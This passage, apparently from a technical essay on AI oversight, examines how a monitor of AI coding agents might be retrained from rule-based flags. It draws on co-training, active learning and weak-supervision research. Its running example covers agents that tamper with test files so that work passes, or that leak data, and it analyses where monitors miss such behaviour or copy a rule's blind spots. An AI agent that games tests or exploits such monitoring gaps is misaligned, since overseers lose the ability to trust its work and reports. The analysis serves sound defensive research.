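Blum and Mitchell suspected that independence was too strong an assumption. It implies that, apart from the trivial classifiers that give every case the same label, only one division of the cases into two classes is consistent across both views. Unlabelled data would then be almost enough to find that division, and a slight hint would settle which class was which. In monitoring, misbehaviour could then have no subtypes visible in both the transcript and the logs, but leaks and tampering are already two such subtypes.

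An operator can check part of this assumption. Reviewers confirm 800 bad sessions among the monitor's flags and can sort them by type. If the rule fired on about 30% of each type, a single value of *b* is plausible. If it fired on three quarters of the leaks and almost none of the tampering, the operator should expect the rule to improve the monitor only on leaks. The check does not cover kinds of misbehaviour the monitor has never caught.

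### When the rule reads the monitor's own input

For the rule about test files, the derivation fails where it replaces P(fires | bad, *x*) with a constant. The transcript contains every edit, so it determines whether the rule fires. For any *x* the probability is therefore 0 or 1, and a flexible model can predict the flag perfectly by learning to look for edits to test files, without learning anything about misbehaviour.

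Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate the problem with a rule for labeling reviews. The rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A model that weighs individual words can match these labels exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. It is then no better than the rule on texts that contain them and useless on all others. But when the researchers used the same labels to train a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a sentence into numbers reflecting its meaning, the classifier corrected some of the rule's errors and did reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

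A rule that reads the same text as the model can still produce a model that outperforms it, but for a different reason. Lang and colleagues point out that such a rule always gives the same text the same label, so its errors are not random noise. Their explanation relies on *neighbours*, which are inputs the model tends to treat alike, such as paraphrases. If a mislabelled text has many correctly labelled neighbours, a model that reproduced the wrong label would also have to get many of those neighbours wrong. Reproducing the rule's mistakes would then cause more training error than ignoring them. The improvement therefore depends on the model being unable to easily separate the rule's mistakes from its correct labels.

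The test-file rule makes that separation very easy, because its trigger is easy to spot in a transcript. The bounds that Lang and colleagues prove also don't cover this rule, because they assume that a rule mislabels fewer than half of the labelled examples in each true class. If a pass counts as the label "benign", the rule mislabels 70% of bad sessions. If a pass counts as no label, every labelled benign session is labelled wrongly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a retrained monitor copies the rule or goes beyond it.

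*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that when a strong model trains on a weak model's labels, its improvement over the weak model grows with how much the two disagree. An operator who measures progress by how closely the monitor matches the rule's flags may therefore be rewarding the wrong result.

### Hiding the trigger

One possible remedy is to hide the text that the rule checks from the monitor during training. For the test-file rule, the operator would delete every edit to a test file from the transcripts, then train the monitor to predict from the remaining text whether the rule had fired. The monitor would have to rely on other evidence, such as repeated failures before the edit or an evasive final report, which might also accompany cheating that doesn't involve editing tests.

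In a 2000 study of text classification, Nigam and Ghani found that algorithms that exploit a natural, independent split of the features outperform those that don't. There is some evidence that an artificial split may also help when no natural one exists.

However, deleting the edits from a transcript doesn't remove every sign of them. The agent may write "I have updated the expected values" in its final report, or the number of passing tests may jump for no visible reason. The user's request is a bigger problem, because "Please update the tests for the new date format" predicts an edit almost perfectly, yet most sessions that begin this way are benign. A model trained on the redacted transcripts could learn to flag users who ask for test changes. The operator could delete these requests too, but a monitor needs them to tell legitimate edits from illegitimate ones.

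It might be better to train a separate model on the reduced transcripts and add its score to the monitor's, so that the monitor can still use the full text. For cheating that never involves a test file, the separate model could help only to the extent that the surrounding context resembles that of test tampering.

Network logs are more independent of the transcript, because a different system records them and the agent's own account of events cannot alter them. They are therefore the better source of labels, provided that the log rule responds to the kinds of misbehaviour the operator cares about. Some dependence remains, because the transcript still contains many of the commands that caused the traffic. The amount varies between deployments, and can be large when almost everything the agent does passes through logged commands.

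### What disagreement reveals about error

If two classifiers use evidence that is related only through the true label, their rate of disagreement also limits how often each is wrong. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves this for classifiers that may abstain. Intuitively, only the label can make the two classifiers agree more often than chance, so strong agreement means that both carry a lot of information about the label.

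To state the bound for the monitor's misses, take the sessions that the rule flags and let *D* be the share of them that the monitor passes. With enough data to ignore sampling error, the bound is

monitor's miss rate ≤ *D* ÷ (1 − 2*D*).

A similar bound holds for false alarms, with *D* as the share of rule-passed sessions that the monitor flags. With finite data, a sampling error ε increases the numerator by ε and reduces the denominator by 2ε. This error grows with the complexity of the classifiers and shrinks as the sample grows. The denominator must be positive for both labels, so the two classifiers must agree more often than not on each label. Even then, unlabelled data can only show that the classifiers have found the right two groups. Identifying the bad group takes a few labelled cases.

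The running example fails this test. The rule flags 1,290 sessions and the monitor passes 1,030 of them, so *D* is 80% and the denominator is negative. The bound gives no limit, even though the checks were assumed to be independent and the monitor catches 80% of bad sessions. Most of the disagreement comes from the rule's false alarms. With this monitor, *D* falls below one half only if the rule's precision is above about 62%. Treating the rule's passes as "no opinion" doesn't help, because the rule would then never give the label "benign" and the theorem requires both labels.

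The same two checks would give a more useful result on a test set of 1,000 bad and 1,000 benign sessions. The rule would flag 310 sessions, and the monitor would pass about 70 of them. *D* would be 22.5%, and the bound would limit the monitor's miss rate to 41%, about twice its true value of 20%. The bound on false alarms would still exceed 100%. But an operator would need to know the labels to assemble such a balanced set, and could then measure the errors directly.

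Without independence, low disagreement can be misleading. A monitor that has learned to copy the test-file rule agrees with it on every session, so *D* is zero and the formula gives a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 70%. A smaller disagreement set after retraining is therefore not evidence that the monitor misses less.

### Abney's weak dependence

Researchers soon looked for conditions that real data could satisfy. Haffari and Sarkar (2012) credit Steven Abney with showing that independence between views is a remarkably powerful assumption and that real data often violate it. Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, proposed a weaker one, *weak dependence*. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), state it as follows. Let *S*₁ be any set of bad cases picked out by one view and *S*₂ any set picked out by the other. For some constant α greater than zero,

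P(*S*₂ | *S*₁) ≥ α × P(*S*₂),

where all probabilities are taken over bad cases only. Full independence is the case where the two probabilities are equal. Weak dependence allows a group of bad cases to be rarer among those the rule catches than it is overall, but never absent. (*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) uses a different version, which sets an upper limit on how much groups in the two views can overlap.)

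Under this condition, success on the cases in *S*₁ carries over to the rest. If a monitor misses at most a share ε of the bad sessions that the rule flags, it misses at most ε ÷ α of all bad sessions.

The test-file rule violates the condition. If *S*₂ is the set of transcripts in which agents cheat without touching a test file, the left side is zero, so no positive α satisfies it.

The log rule that mostly catches leaks might pass, but only narrowly. Tampering makes up 60% of all bad sessions but only 2% of the bad sessions that the rule flags, so α can be at most 1/30. To guarantee that it misses at most 20% of all bad sessions, the monitor would have to miss at most one in 150 of those the rule flags, or two in 300. The guarantee still holds in theory, but an operator could hardly rely on it, because a model can easily ignore six tampering sessions among 300.

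### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues weaken the condition further. Their idea is that learning can spread from case to case as long as the two views don't divide the bad cases into sealed-off groups. Suppose each classifier is confident about some of the bad cases. The distribution is *ε-expanding* if, for every possible pair of such confident sets *S*₁ and *S*₂,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

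Each classifier can learn from the cases where only the other is confident. The condition requires that these cases never run out while a substantial group remains that neither classifier covers, and it must hold for every pair of sets that could arise during training. The running example gives an excellent-looking ratio for one such pair. Of the 1,000 bad sessions, both checks flag 240, exactly one flags 620 and neither flags 140, so the ratio is 620 ÷ 140, or about 4.4.

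In one of the paper's examples, bad sessions fall into ten equally common patterns in the logs and ten in the transcripts. Each log pattern occurs with only three transcript patterns, and vice versa. The example also assumes that a model can learn a whole pattern from a few labelled examples. A rule that recognises three log patterns catches 30% of bad sessions. Those three patterns can be linked to as many as nine transcript patterns, so a monitor trained on the rule's correct flags could catch 90%. This is possible even though the log and transcript patterns are neither independent nor weakly dependent, since most pairs never occur together.

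The links between log patterns and transcript patterns could also limit what the monitor learns. If the rule's three log patterns occur only with the same three transcript patterns, the monitor learns those three and stops at 30%. This could happen with leaks and tampering. If every leak looks like a leak in both the log and the transcript, and all tampering looks like tampering in both, then two classifiers confident about leaks never disagree on a bad session, and nothing they learn from each other helps them detect tampering.

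A fixed rule makes poor use of expansion, even where log patterns and transcript patterns are well linked. In co-training, the monitor would label cases for a log classifier, which would learn more log patterns and then label more transcripts for the monitor. Balcan and colleagues prove that this exchange can reach any desired accuracy, given suitable learners. With a fixed rule, the process stops after one step, when the monitor has learned the transcript patterns that occur together with the log patterns the rule already recognises. To get the full benefit, an operator would have to replace the rule with a second learned model that reads the logs, and retrain both models on each other's confident cases.

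Their proof also requires that neither learner is ever confident and wrong, and unreviewed flags with a precision of 23% fall far short of that. In simulations at error rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, Balcan and colleagues found that wrong labels eventually spread through the benign cases until overall accuracy fell. Adjudication can fix this. If reviewers confirm each of the rule's flags, the monitor trains on 300 sessions that really are bad, and how far those labels spread depends on the links between patterns instead of on the rule's false alarms. In *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, Wang and Zhou later described the process as labels propagating through two linked views and derived a necessary and sufficient condition for it to succeed.

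## What active learning from disagreements guarantees

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which cases a person labels, whereas in co-training one classifier's verdicts become another's training labels. An operator who adjudicates the disagreement set is doing a kind of active learning. Some of the field's oldest algorithms also select cases by disagreement and have strong guarantees. However, those guarantees depend on which classifiers are disagreeing, and one monitor paired with one fixed rule does not meet the conditions.

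### Keeping every classifier that fits the labels

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, start from a set of candidate classifiers and assume that one of them is perfect. They also assume that the labels contain no errors. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, sets out their algorithm formally. In words, it works like this:

1. Let *V* be the set of candidates that fit every label so far. At the start, *V* contains all of them.
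2. Take the next unlabelled case. If every classifier in *V* gives it the same verdict, don't ask for a label.
3. If any two classifiers in *V* disagree about the case, ask for its label and remove every classifier that got it wrong.
4. When the budget for labels runs out, return any classifier still in *V*.

The cases on which at least two members of *V* disagree form the *region of disagreement*.

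Suppose that every session has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, that the scores are spread evenly, and that a session is bad exactly when its score reaches some unknown threshold. The candidates are all the possible thresholds. Once a reviewer has judged a session scoring 0.62 benign and one scoring 0.71 bad, the threshold must lie between those scores, and all the remaining candidates classify every session outside that gap the same way. The algorithm requests labels only for sessions inside the gap, and each label moves one end of it inwards. Labelling a random session from the gap removes at least a quarter of it on average, so 25 labels are enough to bring its expected width below 0.001. Always choosing the midpoint would take only ten. Labelling sessions at random from the whole range would take about 2,000, because nearly all of them would fall outside the gap and add no information.

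Under the two assumptions, the perfect classifier starts in *V* and stays there, because a correct label can never remove it. When all the classifiers in *V* agree on a case, they agree with the perfect one, so they are right. Any classifier still in *V* can therefore be wrong only inside the region of disagreement. Its error rate is at most the share of cases in that region, which the operator can estimate without more labels.

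### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels the algorithm needs depends on how fast the region shrinks as the worse candidates drop out. Hanneke measures this with the *disagreement coefficient*, θ. Take all the candidates that differ from the perfect classifier on at most a share *r* of cases, and let *D*(*r*) be the share of cases on which at least two of these candidates disagree. Then

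θ = the largest value of *D*(*r*) ÷ *r*, over all *r* > 0.

(Strictly, θ is the supremum of the ratio, which the ratio may approach without reaching.) In the threshold example, the candidates that differ from the true threshold on at most a share *r* of cases lie within *r* of it on either side. They span a region of width 2*r*, so θ is 2.

The coefficient θ determines how many labels it takes to halve the region. Suppose the region covers a share *R* of all cases. With enough random labels from inside it, the algorithm removes every classifier that is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the region. The remaining classifiers are wrong on at most *R*/(2θ) of all cases. By the definition of θ, classifiers that close to the perfect one can disagree on at most θ × *R*/(2θ) = *R*/2 of all cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each halving takes about θ × *d* labels, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard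 measure of how flexible the set of candidates is. Reaching an error rate of ε therefore takes about θ × *d* × log(1/ε) labels, compared with about *d*/ε for labels chosen at random.

Rare misbehaviour can make θ very large. In another of Hanneke's examples, the positive cases lie in an interval from *a* to *b* on the same 0-to-1 scale, and θ is 1/(*b* − *a*) or 4, whichever is larger. If 1% of sessions are bad, θ is 100. It is this large because a classifier that flags only a tiny interval, anywhere on the scale, is wrong on only slightly more than 1% of sessions. Benign labels cannot rule out all such classifiers, so the region of disagreement covers almost everything until a reviewer finds a bad session. Until then, the algorithm chooses sessions almost at random, and it needs 100 labels on average to find the first bad one. An ordinary monitor and a simple rule would both have passed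 many of the sessions it labels.

### Why agreement between a monitor and a rule proves little

A monitor and a rule are also a set of candidates, but there are only two and neither is perfect. In the running example, they agree on 96,450 sessions and are both wrong on 160 of these (140 shared misses and 20 shared false alarms). If the set included a perfect classifier, it would disagree with both of them on all 160. The limit on the error rate doesn't hold either, because a monitor that copied the rule would never disagree with it but would still be wrong on 1,690 sessions.

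Cohn and colleagues met a similar problem with neural networks. Nobody can keep every network that fits a set of labels, so they trained a single network and requested labels where its output was uncertain, between 0.1 and 0.9. In one task, the positive points lay inside two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random sample contained no positive points from the right-hand triangle, and the network became confident that the whole area was negative. Ten rounds of queries refined its outline of the left-hand triangle but did not reveal the other one. A kind of misbehaviour that the monitor and the rule both confidently pass can stay hidden in the same way.

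Their solution was to train two networks that both fit the labels, pushing one to call as few points positive as possible and the other as many as possible. They asked for labels where the two disagreed. If even the network with a strong bias towards "positive" calls a point negative, the existing labels are probably enough to determine that it is negative. On the triangles, this method did consistently better than both random labelling and the shortcut. The gain was smaller on a more practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload. With 2,500 labels, one round of these queries lowered the error rate from 4.82% to 4.21%.

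A rule could replace the network with the positive bias only if it flagged every session that might be bad. A rule that flagged every session where the agent changed a file or made a network connection might come close, but it would flag nearly all of a coding agent's sessions. The rule in the running example misses 70% of bad sessions, so it cannot replace that network.

### Keeping a guarantee when labels are wrong

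Reviewers make mistakes, and in the original algorithm one wrong label can permanently remove the perfect classifier. Later algorithms remove candidates more cautiously. Hanneke describes A² ("agnostic active"), which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford proposed. It drops a classifier only when the labels show with high confidence that another candidate is better. It doesn't need a perfect candidate, because its goal is only to do about as well as the best one available, and it is never much worse than random labelling. But its known advantage over random labelling is smaller than the original algorithm's. Unless the noise has helpful structure, the gap to the best candidate eventually shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, as it does under random labelling.

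Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, object that any method of this kind is brittle, because one mishap, such as a poor approximation, can still exclude the best classifier forever. Their algorithm never excludes a classifier. It gives each case *i* a probability *P*ᵢ of review, always above zero, and then decides at random whether to ask for the label. To make up for the cases it skips, it counts each reviewed case 1/*P*ᵢ times. After *n* cases, the estimated error rate of any classifier is

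(1/*n*) × the sum of 1/*P*ᵢ over the reviewed cases that the classifier gets wrong.

A case with a 1% chance of review counts 100 times if the algorithm selects it and not at all otherwise, which averages out to once. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any classifier, including one the operator thinks of later. It can still be far off in a single sample, because a few cases with large weights may dominate it.

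To set *P*ᵢ, the algorithm finds the classifier that best fits the data so far, then the best-fitting one that gives the opposite verdict on the new case. If the two fit about equally well, it always asks for the label. Otherwise, the probability of asking falls as the second classifier's fit gets worse relative to the first. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that after *n* cases the resulting classifier has roughly the same error guarantee as one trained on all *n* labels. The expected number of labels is at most about 2 × θ × *e* × *n*, plus terms that grow more slowly, where *e* is the error rate of the best candidate classifier.

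That limit doesn't help much when bad cases are rare. If θ is 100, the limit equals *n* when *e* is only 0.5%, so the theory doesn't guarantee that fewer labels will be needed. In the paper's experiments with decision trees, the method needed far fewer labels than ordinary training on a network-intrusion data set and moderately fewer on the ten handwritten digits, but it had hardly any benefit in telling 3s from 5s.

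The monitoring loop never reviews sessions that neither check flags, so weighting the reviewed sessions cannot correct for the missing ones. Random audits would give these sessions some chance of review, but at a low audit rate, the few bad sessions they found would carry very large weights.

### Co-Testing

*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) combines active learning with the separate views used in co-training. Its method, *Co-Testing*, trains one classifier per view on a few labelled cases, then applies the classifiers to the unlabelled ones. Cases that the classifiers label differently are called *contention points*. A person labels one contention point, the algorithm adds it to the training data for every view, and the process repeats. Since two different labels cannot both be right, each answer corrects at least one classifier.

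In the running example, the monitor and the rule have 3,550 contention points. The monitor is wrong on 57% of them, but on only 6% of the 1,030 that the loop uses. On the other 94%, the reviewer's answer corrects the rule, which cannot learn from it.

Muslea and colleagues describe several ways to choose among contention points. The simplest picks one at random. An "aggressive" version picks a case on which both classifiers are very confident, since one of them must be badly wrong. This suits tasks with little noise. In noisy tasks it may select mostly mislabelled cases, so a "conservative" version picks cases on which the classifiers are about equally confident.

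Experiments compared Co-Testing with random labelling and with several active learners that pool all the evidence into one view. They covered three classification tasks: spotting advertisements among web images, finding course home pages, and choosing steps in a system that restructures Japanese text for translation. In the second half of training, none of these alternatives beat Co-Testing by a statistically significant margin, and most did significantly worse, although two committee methods roughly tied with it on advertisements. On course home pages, Co-Testing reached 98% accuracy, while co-training stayed at about 95% even with 180 labelled pages. Co-training did better when labels were very scarce, reaching 95% with only 12 labelled pages, while Co-Testing needed at least 40.

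### A weak view beside two strong ones

One version of Co-Testing also resembles pairing a rule with a monitor. Muslea and colleagues call a view *strong* if it is enough to learn the right answer, and *weak* if it is only enough to learn something strictly broader or narrower. For example, the sender of an email is a weak view when it may show whether the email is about work, but not which work folder the email belongs in.

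The method uses a weak view only to choose among the contention points between two strong views. If the weak view could also define contention points, it would disagree with the strong views on many cases, and correcting its mistakes would bring no benefit. When the weak view disagrees with both strong views on a contention point, both are probably wrong, and a single label can correct them together.

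They tried this on 33 tasks of extracting items such as prices or email addresses from web pages. One strong view located the item from the text before it, and the other from the text after it. The weak view described what the item itself looks like. For a phone number, this might be a number in brackets, another number, a hyphen and a third number. That pattern is enough to recognise a phone number but not to tell an office line from a fax line. Each method started with two labelled examples and could get labels for up to 18 more.

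| Method | Tasks learned perfectly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Co-Testing, weak view selects contention points | 30 |
| Co-Testing, random contention points | 28 |
| Query-by-Bagging (a committee trained on resampled data) | 12 |
| Random labelling | 7 |

Most of the improvement came from having two strong views. The weak view added only two tasks, but it made learning faster. With it, one query was enough for 11 tasks, compared with four without it.

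This use of a weak view does not transfer directly to a monitor that only flags or passes. Two extraction rules can return different strings that are both wrong, but if two monitors disagree and the only possible verdicts are "bad" and "benign", one of them must be right. When both are wrong, they agree, so the case is never a contention point. The method could work with monitors that also identify the suspicious action, as Kezendirane's did, because two monitors could pick out different harmless actions while a rule picked out the real problem. The test-file rule isn't strictly a weak view either, because it is both broader than misbehaviour (it flags legitimate edits) and narrower (it misses cheating that leaves the tests alone).

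An operator could still run two monitors on different evidence and review the sessions that the rule flagged but both monitors passed. However, if the second monitor were as good as the first and their errors were independent, these sessions would include about 12 bad ones and roughly 950 benign ones.

In the three tasks that Co-Testing failed to learn, one strong view was much less accurate than the other, so most contention points were mistakes by the less accurate view. Labeling these points helped little, because the more accurate view was already right about them and the other could not learn the correct answer. The 970 false alarms in the disagreement set are similarly of little use, except as hard negatives.

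Wang and Zhou (2010), in *Multi-View Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, prove that querying contention points can also work when no classifier is perfect. They require a form of expansion, meaning that for every pair of classifiers training might produce, the rate of contention points must be at least some fixed fraction of the rate of shared errors. This requirement fails for any monitor that is able to copy the rule, because a monitor that did so would share the rule's errors and have no contention points with it. It fails for such a monitor even in the running example, where 3,550 contention points and 160 shared errors seem to satisfy it easily.

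Their best result also assumes that training on contention points never makes a classifier worse on cases where the two classifiers already agreed. With this assumption, the number of labels needed grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε, where ε is the gap to the best possible error rate. Even this result guarantees only that at least one of two combined classifiers will be accurate, without identifying which. One flags a case if either view does, and the other flags it only if both do.

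### Networks that train only when they disagree

Researchers have also used disagreement to reduce the harm from wrong labels. Late in ordinary training, a network already gets most correctly labelled examples right, so many of the remaining corrections come from wrong labels. *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) proposes training two networks side by side. In each small batch, the algorithm updates both networks only on the examples where they disagree, using the given labels.

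The experiment used 13,233 photographs of faces, which an online service had labeled "male" or "female" by guessing from each person's name. The networks trained normally for the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps so that their disagreements would be informative. On the noisier of two versions of the data, accuracy at the end of training, averaged across the two classes, was 92.2% with the method and 88.9% with ordinary training. On the cleaner version, the figures were 93.7% and 92.8%.

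Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that errors the two classifiers share at the start can last forever. They consider cases so unrelated that learning about one doesn't affect any other. Two linear classifiers start with random weights, so each has an even chance of being wrong about any given case, and both are wrong about roughly a quarter of the cases. The classifiers agree on those cases, so the algorithm never updates on them. With enough cases, the final error rate is almost certain to be at least one in eight, even if every label is correct and training never stops. If the two classifiers start out identical, they never disagree and so never learn anything.

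Starting with ordinary training removes the problem in this example when all the labels are correct. If a small share μ of the labels is wrong, an error rate on the order of μ³ is likely to remain.

Disagreement does not filter out wrong labels either. Han, Yao and colleagues point out in *Co-teaching* (2018) that wrong labels occur throughout the data, including in the examples on which the networks disagree. When they ran Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's method on handwritten digits, the labels of the examples it selected were no more accurate than those in the data as a whole.

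Co-teaching relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. In each batch, each of two networks selects the examples with the smallest *loss*, meaning those whose labels best match its own predictions, and the other network trains on them. Because the two networks start from different random weights, each can filter out some errors that the other would keep. The share of examples they discard rises until it matches the estimated share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. The table gives some of their accuracy results on correctly labelled test images.

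| Images and wrong labels | Ordinary training | Update on disagreement | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20% random | 94.1% | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Digits, 50% random | 66.1% | 81.2% | 91.3% |
| Digits, 45% systematic | 56.5% | 58.0% | 87.6% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), 50% random | 48.9% | 51.5% | 74.0% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), 45% systematic | 49.5% | 48.8% | 72.6% |

In the "systematic" rows, all mislabeled examples of a given class have the same wrong label. These errors resemble a rule's false alarms more than random noise does. Updating on disagreement alone hardly helped in these rows.

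In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) found that the two networks in co-teaching gradually come to agree and stop filtering each other's errors. The method then works much like a single network choosing its own training data. Their version, Co-teaching+, keeps only the examples on which the networks disagree, and the networks then exchange those with the smallest loss. On a harder image set with 50% random errors, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2%. With 45% systematic errors, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.4% to 26.5%.

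### How a fixed rule differs from a second network

In all these training methods, the labels come from outside the two networks. But if the operator skips adjudication, the rule both selects the case and supplies its label. About 94% of the labels in the disagreement set would then be wrong, well above the 50% maximum that Han and colleagues tested.

Selecting examples by small loss would not fix such a set. The monitor passed all 1,030 sessions, so the label "bad" conflicts with its verdict on every one, and the 60 real misses would look just as mislabelled as the 970 false alarms. The method would keep the sessions the monitor came closest to flagging and discard its most confident misses, which are the most important to train on.

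A second network also changes during training, while the rule does not. When two networks learn from one example, their predictions on others shift too, so they may begin to disagree about a case that both used to get wrong, and that case can then enter the training data. With a fixed rule, a shared miss can never enter the disagreement set, even if retraining on other sessions leads the monitor to flag it.

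## What the retrained monitor copies from the rule

Retraining can lead a monitor to catch sessions that the rule has never flagged, but it can also teach the monitor little more than the rule's own pattern. A monitor could take over four things from the test-file rule:

- The *trigger* is the edit to a test file, which the monitor comes to treat as suspicious in itself.
- The *false alarms* are the kinds of legitimate work that the rule flags, such as updating tests at a user's request.
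- The *scope* is the rule's limit on what counts as bad. A monitor that copies it stops flagging cheating that leaves the tests alone.
- The *concept* is what the programmer wrote the rule to catch, which is tampering with the standard of success.

Only the concept helps the monitor catch more than the rule does. A monitor can also copy one of these without the others. For example, it could learn to flag users who ask for test changes, which would copy the false alarms without relying on the edits themselves. An operator can check for each with a different set of sessions:

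| What the monitor copied | What to test it on | Sign that it copied this |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The same session twice, once with the test files renamed throughout so that the rule no longer matches them | The suspicion score changes although the conduct is the same |
| False alarms | Benign sessions that the rule flags | The monitor flags more of them than before retraining |
| Scope | Misbehaviour that the rule cannot flag | The monitor misses more of it than before |
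| Concept | Kinds of tampering that the training data left out | The monitor misses less of it, with no more false alarms |

Bad sessions in which the agent edited a test file don't show whether the monitor copied the rule or learned the concept, because it would flag them either way.

### A model trained on rules for reading X-ray reports

An older medical experiment measured how much a model can improve on the rules that labelled its training data. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with a rule-based program that reads radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. For each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, the program searches the report for words from a hand-made list, then applies grammatical rules to classify the finding as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on the program's labels for 190,460 reports.

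The model reproduced the program's labels almost perfectly on reports held back from training, with an F1 score of 0.977 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score). The researchers then compared the labels from several labellers with a radiologist's labels on 687 reports from another institution.

| Labeller | F1 against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.743 |
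| Model trained only on the program's labels | 0.755 |
| Model trained only on radiologists' labels for 1,000 reports | 0.705 |
| Model trained on the program's labels, then the radiologists' | 0.775 |
| CheXbert (the same two stages, with medical pretraining and reworded reports) | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

Out of 9,618 labels, the model trained only on the program's labels got just eight more right than the program did, and it did worse where a report affirmed a finding. CheXbert got 131 more right than the program.

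The model corrected some of the program's errors. It recognised "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and treated "cannot be entirely excluded" as an expression of doubt, although no rule covered the phrase. It also copied others, failing to count a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly and taking a report that doctors had removed a patient's catheter lines as evidence that the lines were there. It made new errors too, such as reading "and/or" as a sign of doubt.

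A monitor trained on a rule's flags might similarly learn to recognise edits to test files that an agent makes with an unusual command. That would fill gaps in the rule without going beyond its scope. The experiment cannot show whether a model would discover a new kind of finding, because the list of 14 findings was fixed. The program's labels were also much better training data than the test-file rule's flags, since they were correct much more often and marked findings as absent as well as present.

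### How selection by keyword biases reviewed data

A model can learn the wrong feature from correctly labelled cases if a keyword search chose them. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets. The dataset's creators had searched for words likely to occur alongside abuse, and people had then labelled the results. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators, and the sexist ones among them made "football", "sport" and "commentator" strong predictors of abuse.

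Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on this set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but no more than about 5% were abusive. The classifier's F1 was 80.5 out of 100 within the original data, but only 60.9 on a different set of tweets that other researchers had sampled more randomly. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, which were also sampled more evenly, scored 85.8 on the same tweets.

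A pattern match selects every session in the disagreement set, much as keywords selected the tweets. Once reviewers have labelled the sessions, the match alone no longer predicts the label, but other incidental features could. In the Twitter data, 99% of the racist tweets came from one account and more than 70% of the sexist ones from two, so a classifier could do well by recognising the authors' style. If most of the 60 confirmed bad sessions came from one customer's code or one version of an agent, the monitor could learn to recognise that code or version instead of the misbehaviour.

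*Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper by Wiegand and others, reports that detectors still do badly on abuse that contains no abusive words, and attributes this partly to how researchers build their data sets.

### Rule labels against a few correct ones

Training a model on labels from rules and other low-effort sources is called *weak supervision*. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that published results had greatly overstated its benefits. Researchers typically used correctly labelled examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training, but did not count the effort of labelling them. Without these examples, five methods tested on eight language data sets either could not run or barely beat the rules' own labels. Training a model directly on about ten correct examples per class was enough to beat a leading weak supervision method on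 most of the classification tasks.

If this held for monitors, an operator might do better to pay for a few reviews than to train on thousands of unreviewed flags. In the running example, finding ten bad sessions would take about 170 reviews from the disagreement set, or about 45 from the sessions that only the monitor flagged.

But in *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the earlier data sets were too easy. Most had few classes of roughly equal size and needed no specialist knowledge. On two harder tasks, sorting banking queries into 77 kinds and product reviews into 31, a model trained only on correct labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one also trained on rule labels.

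Their third example is closer to monitoring. The task was to find eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, and more than 90% of the sentences contained none. A law student wrote the rules. One model was trained on the rules' labels and then on correct ones, and another only on correct labels. The first stayed about five percentage points ahead, even when both used all 200 correct labels available. A random sample of 200 such sentences would contain fewer than 20 unfair clauses, or two or three of each kind, so it is not surprising that rules helped. Misbehaviour by AI agents is also rare and varied. However, the legal rules covered every kind of clause the model had to find, whereas a single rule about test files covers only one kind of cheating.

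Zhu and colleagues also studied how correct labels undo a bias that a model has learned from rules. They trained models on rule labels, then on small sets of correct labels, and varied the share of correct labels that matched the rule labels. Performance was best when about half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. Correct labels that match the rule labels appear to reinforce the bias. Training only on correct labels that contradicted the rules still worked fairly well on most of the data sets.

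This is useful for an operator who has already trained on unreviewed flags and wants to repair the damage. In a fully reviewed disagreement set, only 6% of the labels match the rule's. The operator could raise this to 50% by adding the 240 bad sessions that both checks flagged and using only 300 of the benign sessions. Reviewing only the most blatant test edits would be a poor choice, because most of the resulting labels would agree with the rule.

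### When a strong model outperforms a weak teacher

The models in most of these experiments were small by current standards. A more capable monitor might already understand what tampering is, so that the rule's flags only have to bring this knowledge out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea by training models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much weaker models. They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

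(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0%, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels scores 100%. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often scored above 50%. On chess puzzles, scores ranged from almost 0% with the weakest teachers to more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually scored only about 10%.

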